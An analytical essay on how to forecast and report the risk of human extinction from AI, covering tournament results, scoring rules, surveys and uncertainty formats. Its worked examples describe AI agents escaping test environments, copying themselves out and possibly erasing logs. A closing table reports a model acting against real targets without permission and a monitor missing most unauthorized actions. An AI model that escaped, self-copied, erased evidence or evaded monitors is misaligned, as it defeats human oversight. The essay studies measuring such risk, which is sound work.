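Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. The evidence they shared may have fitted both views about equally well, or they may have been stubborn, and we can't tell which from the tournament. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Narayanan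 and Kapoor report that FRI traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

A good record doesn't guarantee a low estimate, either. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that Samotsvety, a team of successful competitive forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. People might survive a takeover, so the chance of extinction could be lower, but it would be as low as 0.38 per cent only if at least 98 per cent of takeovers left survivors.

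### How a forecast is marked

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Let q be the probability that a forecaster gives an event. The *Brier score* is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. For both, lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
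|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Both rules are *proper*, meaning a forecaster expects the lowest penalty if she states her real credence. Someone who believes 10 per cent and says so expects a Brier penalty of 0.09, but would expect 0.10 if she said 20 per cent. The rules differ most in how they treat a confident mistake. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, whereas the log penalty is infinite for assigning zero probability to something that happens.

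The difference between two forecasters' log penalties is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the log score compares forecasters the way Bayes' rule compares rival models. If people are still alive at the end of 2100, the median AI expert in the XPT will receive a penalty of 0.030 and the median superforecaster 0.004. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.03 in favour of the superforecaster, which is very weak evidence after 78 years.

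### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and a shorter post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, report the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

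| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions aren't independent, because all four came out high for much the same reason, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. If they were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The real ratio may be closer to the 2 or 4 to 1 that a single row provides.

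The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were more accurate in only one. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

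Neither group's typical member beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. I would not conclude that anyone should use these algorithms to forecast extinction, because the no-change algorithm gives extinction a probability of zero and would keep an excellent score until extinction happened.

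Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. A government that listened only to the best forecasters would therefore still not know which extinction probability to adopt.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and the noise pulls any correlation towards zero. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. The next batch of questions, due in 2030, will measure skill better. One of them asks whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts put it at 9 per cent.

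The mistakes about AI progress may also affect estimates of risk in a way that a correlation across all participants doesn't capture. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those two figures, ignores intermediate rates of progress and gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance should put the risk at 2.8 per cent. If the surprises of the past few years raise her probability of rapid progress to 50 per cent, her estimate of the risk should rise to 6 per cent. But the 2 and 10 per cent figures are themselves forecasts that nobody has checked.

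### A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record couldn't reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. They estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G with the log score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

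A footnote in the essay explains the calculation. G loses anything only on events with a true probability p below her floor ε, which is 0.01 here. Her expected extra log penalty on such an event is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)].

Averaged over all events, including the 99 per cent on which she and F agree, this loss is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per event. The footnote compares it with the variance of the forecasters' scores, which it gives as about 0.1.

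The exact variance of the log score in this set-up is 0.25. If F and G each answer N *different* questions, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 0.5/N, and F has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead when

N = 0.5 × (1.645 / 0.000025)² ≈ 2.2 billion.

That is even worse than the essay's rough figure. But nearly all of the variance comes from luck in which events happen, and F and G share that luck if they answer the *same* questions. Their scores are identical on 99 questions out of 100, so the difference between their scores has a variance of only about 0.000025 per question. Using that variance instead of 0.5, the number of questions needed is about 110,000.

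| Score | Different questions | The same questions | Of these, true probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier | 1.9 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |

(These figures use a normal approximation. Only about five of the unlikely events would actually happen, and allowing for that raises the last two columns by roughly a quarter.)

The other questions contribute nothing, so a tournament made up entirely of unlikely events would need only a thousand or so. G's error is also mild. Events spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent have an average probability of 0.5 per cent, so her forecasts are typically too high by a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who say 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million, an error that is easier to detect. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance and none of them happens, there was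 only a 5 per cent chance of that result if her forecasts were right. This calculation applies the 3/n rule for a record without catastrophe to a forecaster.

So the exaggeration can be detected if the same forecasters answer enough questions about rare events, but nobody has such a record yet. The XPT had 172 questions of all kinds, and a person would need years to answer a thousand carefully. Detecting that someone says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in a million would take about 30,000 questions, so the method becomes impractical well before the smallest risks.

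Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score encourages exaggeration. They think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will rationally report the higher end, because the score penalises a low forecast so severely if the event happens. In another footnote they say, more accurately, that she does best by reporting the mean of her range. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 2 per cent, she should report about 1 per cent. That is far above the lower possibility, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is her actual probability that the event will happen.

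### Whether the skill carries over

Even a perfect record on a thousand other rare events would not show that a forecaster can predict human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, because forecasting elections is too unlike forecasting aliens. They think forecasts of extinction from AI have the same problem, because there is no reference class from which to calculate a frequency or test a forecaster's skill.

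Narayanan and Kapoor accept that how well past cases guide a forecast is a matter of degree. A record of coin tosses is an excellent guide to the next toss, and an insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers it uses. Geopolitical events are harder to match to past cases. Philip Tetlock, who helped to organize the XPT, notes that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

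The two repeated their argument in October 2026 and said current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks the same kinds of people about AI progress and its effects.

Defenders of extinction forecasts reply that everyone relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a number is clearer than a word such as "negligible". They also point to successful forecasts of events that looked unique. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still dismissing the idea. The invasion began on 24 February. Defenders also argue that someone repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves deserves less trust when she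 calls it hype.

The point about clarity is right, and it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor too. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities without numbers. But stating a credence clearly isn't evidence that it is accurate. The Ukraine example doesn't help much either, because forecasters could watch troop movements and compare earlier invasions, and they learned the answer within weeks.

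The reply about surprises is the strongest of the three, but it supports trust in only part of an extinction estimate. Forecasts of AI abilities resolve quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, up from 1.5 hours in April. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours. They also expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, so they no longer seem to expect slower progress than the experts. A forecaster who keeps getting such questions right earns trust on whether very capable AI will arrive by some date, which is the first of Carlsmith's six steps, but she has no comparable record on the step from enormous damage to permanent disempowerment.

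A good forecaster weighs evidence sensibly, avoids overconfidence and changes her mind by the right amount. These habits probably carry over to forecasts of human extinction, and are a reason to prefer her judgement to that of someone without them. But they can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. The observer of the hidden coin could be perfectly calibrated on all the tosses the device displayed and still be wrong about the coin by a factor of four.

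### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from people who have no forecasting record. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The researchers gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier.

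The question combines extinction with an outcome that people could survive, and this version sets no time limit. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey randomly assigns each person one of three wordings, including one that asks about the next hundred years, and the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. That suggests the answer is fairly stable, though it may also mean that respondents pay little attention to dates.

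On another topic, a change in wording moved the answer by 56 years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, says that researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every *occupation*, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts doesn't claim to know the reason. People whose answers about technology depend this much on phrasing may not have a precise view about extinction either.

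The survey's sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, or 10 per cent. About 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If nothing is known about the people who didn't reply, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if none of the non-respondents hold it, to 95 per cent, if all of them do. The true share is probably far from either extreme, since most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in the previous round. But worried researchers may still be more likely to reply, and the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

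Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before anyone had spoken. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder effect among AI researchers, who often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world. They acknowledge that there are also reasons people might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict AI.

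Even if everyone had replied, the survey would have identified what AI researchers believe, not the risk itself. Their beliefs differ widely. The commentator Richard Hanania notes that the lower quartile is 1 per cent and the upper quartile 25 per cent, and asks what a non-expert should do with a field that can't agree. Such estimates can at least be used to track how opinion changes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who works at FRI, compares risk forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. But economists can check those expectations against actual inflation every year, and forecasts of extinction can't be checked that way.

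### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal scoring* is an attempt to reward good forecasts on questions that won't resolve in time. The organizers pay each forecaster according to how well she predicts the forecasts of others. The XPT used this method for its long-range questions.

Under one scoring method, a forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the median answer of a separate group. If she expects that group to work hard and get near the truth, her best prediction of their median is her own best estimate of the truth. Researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, and it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

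The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions in the case of AI. If everyone expects everyone else to say 3 per cent, then saying 3 per cent earns the best score, whatever the real risk is. The same would be true of 0.38 or 40 per cent. Now that FRI has published the 2022 medians, future forecasters have an obvious number to converge on, so the range of estimates could shrink over several tournaments even if nobody learns anything about AI.

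Agreement among forecasters is evidence about the world only if they know something relevant and reached their answers by at least partly independent routes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers typically answered the AI Impacts question with about 10 per cent, which is also the median answer of the researchers in the latest survey. But the models learned from much the same writing, including a great deal of discussion of p(doom). If their errors had an average correlation of 0.5, all 241 would carry about as much information as two independent forecasters (241 / (1 + 240 × 0.5)).

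### A ladder of smaller disasters

Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project in which AI systems forecast losses smaller than extinction. According to Harford, the largest loss it covers is a tenth of the world's population. Its forecasts give a less than 0.5 per cent chance that AI will kill around a billion people by 2030.

People will be able to observe the lower rungs, provided they agree beforehand on what counts as a loss caused by AI. If an AI system helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers and patients die, someone has to decide whether the cause was the AI, the criminal or the hospital's old software. With a rule for such cases, outcomes on these rungs can be used to distinguish between forecasters. LEAP has a similar question, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median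 expert gave it 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters over the public by 2 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favour the public by slightly more. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, so the question may be resolved early.

A "no" on the highest rungs provides almost no evidence about which forecast was better. If AI hasn't killed a billion people by 2030, that result is only 1.005 times as probable on a forecast of 0.05 per cent as on one of 0.5 per cent. A "yes" would be very informative, but it would require a catastrophe. The rungs also overlap, since a disaster that kills a million people settles every question below it. Ten resolved rungs may therefore provide only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

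Unlike people, AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions in a day, so they could take a test with a thousand unlikely events, enough to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The main constraint would then be the supply of events that resolve. But each track record belongs to a particular model, and a company may replace that model long before its forecasts for 2030 resolve.

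The ladder also stops well short of extinction. Extending its pattern upwards would rely on the kind of curve that could not determine how likely the largest wars are, and reaching extinction would still require an estimate of the chance that a disaster which kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone. The XPT medians imply a rough figure for this step across all causes, because the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 30 per cent for the experts (6 out of 20) and 11 per cent for the superforecasters (1 out of 9). Nobody in either group has ever had a forecast of that step scored.

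## Ways to report uncertainty without one number

A single extinction probability mixes what the analyst measured with what she assumed, and readers can't separate the two. Several existing formats keep them apart. Econometricians report ranges under stated assumptions, some philosophers and statisticians use sets of probabilities, risk analysts can use belief functions, and climate scientists rate confidence and likelihood on separate scales.

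To compare these ways of reporting uncertainty, suppose that AI agents broke out of their test environments 1,000 times last year, and a regulator wants to know how often an escaped agent copied itself to an outside computer. Investigators have complete logs for 600 breakouts, and the agent copied itself in 120 of them. The logs for the other 400 breakouts are missing.

### Ranges under layered assumptions

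The outcomes in the 400 missing logs are unknown, like those of the hidden coin's dark tosses, so the share of agents that copied themselves could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the agents with missing logs did, to 52 per cent, if all of them did. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends starting from a range like this one, which requires almost no assumptions, and then adding assumptions one at a time.

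| Assumption added | Range | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The logs that exist are accurate | 12% to 52% | Agents may have altered them |
| Copying was at least as common in unlogged breakouts as in logged ones | 20% to 52% | Crashes may have destroyed logs before the agent could copy itself |
| The two companies involved had the same rate | 20% to 28% | One company's agents may be more capable |
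| Logs went missing at random | 20% | Agents that copied themselves may have erased the evidence |

The second row uses the rate in the logged breakouts, 120 out of 600, as the minimum rate for the unlogged ones. That gives a lower limit of 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 20 per cent.

In the third row, each company had 500 breakouts. The first company kept logs of 450 and found 90 copies, so its rate is between 18 and 28 per cent. The second kept only 150 logs and found 30 copies, so its rate is between 6 and 76 per cent. If both companies had the same rate, it must lie in both ranges, so it can't exceed 28 per cent. This assumption is partly testable, because ranges that didn't overlap would have refuted it, whereas no pattern in the logs could refute the assumption in the last row.

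When analysts combine ranges in this way, the narrowest one isn't always the most useful. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients have survival rates somewhere within 40 to 70, 20 to 60 and 50 to 100 per cent. If the rate is the same for all three, it is between 50 and 60 per cent. The third range sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper, so the first adds nothing even though it is the narrowest.

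Manski calls the trade-off in the table the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The law doesn't measure how credible any assumption is, but with a layered table, readers can stop at the last row they accept. Two people who would otherwise argue about 20 and 45 per cent can see that they disagree about whether the companies had the same rate. The usual alternative is what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", in which experts publish contradictory exact predictions based on different assumptions, and most published values of p(doom) fit this description.

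People often complain that such ranges are too wide to use. William Cochran was one of three statisticians who suggested a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but he later played the idea down for that reason. Manski replies that if the credible range is wide, researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like.

All four rows describe last year's breakouts, but a regulator cares more about next year's. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, considers a study that covers only a known fraction of the relevant population. Suppose last year's models will cause 70 per cent of next year's breakouts and a new model will cause the rest. Even if the old models still copy themselves in 20 to 28 per cent of their breakouts, the new one might do so in none or all of its own, so the overall share next year could be anywhere from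 14 to 50 per cent. If new models cause all the breakouts, the range is 0 to 100 per cent again.

### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers think that weak evidence doesn't justify a precise credence, and represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise probability. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule, and the results form the new set. Suppose the members' credences in a high-risk model range from 1 to 99 per cent. Evidence that favours the model by 10 to 1 changes the range to 9 to 99.9 per cent, and evidence that favours it by 10,000 to 1 raises every member's credence to at least 99 per cent.

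A person who claims to know nothing about whether a model is true might include every probability between 0 and 1 in her range. Her range will then stay the same whatever she learns. Evidence that favours the model by a million to one raises a starting probability of one in a million to 50 per cent, but it raises a starting probability of one in a trillion to only one in a million. Every final probability has some starting probability that leads to it, so the range remains 0 to 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

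Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes someone who begins with every possible opinion about a coin and sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Her range of probabilities for heads on the next toss is still 0 to 1. The same would happen with the breakouts if investigators recovered all the logs and found that agents had copied themselves in 200 of the 1,000 cases. The whole committee would agree that last year's share was 20 per cent, but some members were so sure beforehand that agents nearly always copy themselves that the 1,000 cases would hardly change their credence about the next breakout.

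The philosopher James Joyce accepts this result, arguing that someone who knows nothing about a coin also knows nothing about how tosses should change her opinion of it. For people who dislike the result, he suggested excluding members with extreme starting credences. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. If the members start between 10 and 90 per cent, their range will always include everything from 10 to 90 per cent, because some of them hold moderate opinions very stubbornly. Vallinder then offers his own restricted committee, which is supposed to learn. But it too limits only the members' starting credences, not their stubbornness, so his proof also applies to it.

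Limiting the members' stubbornness does let the committee learn. Suppose no member treats her initial opinion as worth more than 10 observed breakouts. The committee can still start with every credence from 0 to 1, but after 200 copies in 1,000 breakouts its range is 19.8 to 20.8 per cent. However, the limit of 10 didn't come from the evidence. Vallinder objects more broadly that people who adopt sets of credences to avoid going beyond their evidence have to go beyond it anyway to learn. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences escapes the problem.

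A range of 0 to 100 per cent therefore means different things in the two formats. In Manski's, the present data and assumptions rule nothing out, but better data can narrow the range. As a set of credences with no limit on how stubborn they can be, the range describes a person whose view no evidence could change. A risk report that gives this range for extinction should make clear which meaning applies.

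New information can also widen a range, which statisticians call *dilation*. Suppose the recovered logs show that agents copied themselves in 200 of the 1,000 breakouts. A separate team found that agents left public messages in 100 of the 1,000, but nobody can match the two lists. An investigator gives the next breakout a 20 per cent chance of copying, then learns that the agent left a message. Her range becomes 0 to 100 per cent, because all 100 agents that left messages may have copied themselves, or none may have. If she had learned that there was no message, her range would have become 11 to 22 per cent, because between 100 and 200 of the other 900 agents copied themselves. Either answer replaces her single value with a range around it.

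The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a purer case. Someone takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses the coin. Before you look, the probability of heads is one half. If the statement lands face up, the coin shows heads only if the statement is true, so your range for the probability of heads becomes 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation lands face up.

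Each committee member still obeys the martingale property, under which today's credence is the average of possible later ones, even though this seems to violate it. In the breakout case, the same member would jump to 100 per cent on hearing of a message and drop to 11 per cent on hearing that there was none. Readers can't see this from the range because it doesn't show which member holds which value.

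A range can widen after a new test because the investigator has learned that her case belongs to a smaller group for which she has no data, as when an analyst moves from AI agents in general to one that a company has just built. The wider range doesn't mean that the test was worthless or that the risk went up. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores update rules that can narrow the range instead. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that a range that narrows whatever one observes should be just as unsettling as one that always widens. That seems right, because someone who knows that either result will make her more precise could be more precise already.

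### Belief functions

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts state the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against it. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* in a star is the share of all six sides that definitely have one (1/6), and *plausibility* is the share that could have one (4/6). If she judged only by the three sides she has seen, she would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

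Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, I is ignorance, and the three add up to one. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The original breakout data, with 400 logs missing, give [0.12, 0.48, 0.40]. Belief in copying is therefore 12 per cent and plausibility is 52 per cent, as in the first row of the layered table.

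To get a probability, Lohn uses C / (C + N). For the breakouts this gives 0.12 / 0.60, or 20 per cent, the same answer as in the last row. His formula thus contains the strongest assumption in that table, that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. This matters little when ignorance is small, but in the second of these triplets it determines almost the whole answer:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance splits evenly |
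|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |

Using Lohn's formula, both experts would report a p(doom) of 25 per cent, even though the first claims to know everything relevant and puts the chance at one in four, while the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance works like a prior of 0.5, which is true of the last column but not of his formula.

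Lohn applies the triplets to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with sceptical and concerned participants, whose estimates of existential catastrophe were 0.1 and 25 per cent. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group would give those probabilities, even though both groups' belief in catastrophe is the same, 0.0005. The groups would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened, since the concerned participants also had arguments for expecting catastrophe, such as that more intelligent species have driven others extinct. But nobody asked the participants the questions that would have settled it. He recommends asking every expert to rate the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe separately.

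### Combining experts

The weakest part of the method is the arithmetic for combining experts' assessments. Lohn imagines one expert who assigns 15 per cent to catastrophe and 85 per cent to no catastrophe, and another who assigns 20 and 80 per cent. *Dempster's rule* multiplies their assessments, which gives catastrophe a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and no catastrophe a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.71, which gives catastrophe 4.2 per cent, lower than either expert's figure. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance instead.

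| What the experts meant by the other 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| No catastrophe, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two opening statements can lead to a belief in catastrophe of 3 to 32 per cent. According to *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013), using Dempster's rule means treating the sources as independent and then assuming that they don't contradict each other, and both steps need justification. Experts on AI have mostly read the same arguments, so it is hard to justify treating them as independent. For such cases Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, a kind of average, which would give about 17 per cent for these two experts.

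The rules can also produce a conflict when the experts agree. Suppose both experts assign 15 per cent to catastrophe and the other 85 per cent to no catastrophe. The calculated conflict is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26 per cent. Dempster's rule then lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3 per cent, and Yager's raises its plausibility to 28 per cent. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects Dempster's rule partly because of a similar result, in which combining two reports that agree on a coin's bias gives a much larger bias.

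The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found an even stranger case, adapted here to AI. One expert is 99 per cent certain that people will keep control of AI. Another is 99 per cent certain that AI will take control and people will survive. Each rules out the other's view and gives the remaining 1 per cent to extinction. Extinction is therefore the only outcome that both allow, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards all the combinations in which the experts conflict and divides this weight by the total that remains, which is also 0.0001, so extinction comes out as certain. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is the same however small the experts' probabilities of extinction are, as long as they are above zero.

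Yager's rule gives a more sensible result, with a belief in extinction of 0.01 per cent and the rest assigned to ignorance. Defenders of Dempster's rule say that analysts should first discount unreliable experts, as Lohn does in some of his examples. If each expert is considered 90 per cent reliable, the combined belief in extinction falls from 100 to 1 per cent. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't fix the rule when conflict remains high, and that analysts have no theory for determining in advance when to trust the result.

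Lohn warns that combining evidence can lead to "paradoxical outcomes" and cites Zadeh in an endnote, but he doesn't work through Zadeh's example. He does call the variety of combination rules and results an important shortcoming. The sensible course is to publish each expert's triplet without combining them. Lohn's two questions are useful even to someone who rejects all the combination rules.

### Confidence and likelihood

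The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes uncertainty in words on two separate scales. *Likelihood* terms stand for ranges of probability. "Very likely" means at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66, "unlikely" at most 33 and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. It isn't a probability, so a finding can combine a moderate likelihood with very high confidence. For example, we can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

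The IPCC's 2010 guidance for its authors also covers when to give no probability. If scientists understand a process poorly or can't predict it, authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement and explain what the outcome depends on, without assigning even a level of confidence. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they should state the direction. They should give orders of magnitude, then ranges, then probabilities only as the evidence allows. A likelihood term implies high confidence unless the authors state otherwise.

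The IPCC has followed this advice on important questions. In 2013 it gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but no best estimate, because different lines of evidence disagreed. In 2021, with better evidence, it gave a best estimate of 3°C. That year it also said it couldn't rule out a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. It gave that outcome low confidence and no likelihood.

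For the breakouts, an author who accepted the first three assumptions could call copying "unlikely", since the whole range of 20 to 28 per cent is below 33 per cent, and report medium confidence because so many logs are missing. An author who accepted only the logs would have to give the range of 12 to 52 per cent, because no single term covers it. Extinction from AI should be reported with limited evidence, low agreement and no likelihood term. The likelihood scale would also be too coarse for it, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.9 per cent and one in a billion.

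Agreement is also easy to overvalue. Several dozen groups run climate models, and researchers usually combine the results into one projection, partly because the average has matched past climate better than the typical model. Manski points out that this may just be algebra, since the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors, even for pure guesses. If one forecaster gives extinction 1 per cent and another gives it 90, their average forecast of 45.5 per cent gets a better Brier score than they do on average, whether or not extinction happens. Manski would rather have governments treat every credible model as possibly correct.

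### A table for a risk report

A report on AI risk can combine the useful parts of these formats in a table with one row for each step. Each row gives the result with an interval that covers only sampling error, the conditions under which researchers measured it, and the assumption needed to apply it elsewhere. The table ends at the first step for which nobody has evidence. This example uses the 2026 results for Mythos 5 from AISI and Anthropic.

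| Step | Condition | Measured value | 95% interval | Transfer assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts against real targets without permission | AISI's July challenge, live internet, cyber filters off | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | 11% to 35%, if runs are independent | Real tasks tempt agents as often as this one did |
| A monitor misses an unauthorized action | Recorded actions from an earlier incident, replayed to one monitor | About 99% of actions | None, because actions in one attack aren't independent | Later attacks look similar to the monitor |
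| The agent gets past a block | A few further runs after a first block | No success reported | Too few runs for a useful limit | The agent has no better methods outside the test |
| **First step with no evidence:** the agent causes a disaster that people can't contain | No trials | None | 0% to 100% | None available |

The first two rows can't simply be multiplied, because one is a count of runs and the other is a count of actions. A monitor that misses 99 per cent of actions may still catch most attacks if each attack involves hundreds of actions. The next useful measurement would be the share of attacks in which the monitor flags at least one action.

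## Whether it is honest to stop without a total

A risk report that stops at the first step that has no evidence leaves out the number most readers want. Its author could guess the missing probability, multiply the probabilities together and publish a total. Whether she should depends on how readers would understand that total and whether they can decide anything without it.

### The argument for stopping

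The argument against publishing a total goes like this:

1. Readers treat a published total as a finding.
2. The evidence puts no limit on one of the factors, so the author has to choose its value.
3. Her choice then determines the total.
4. Readers who see only the total can't tell that she made a choice.
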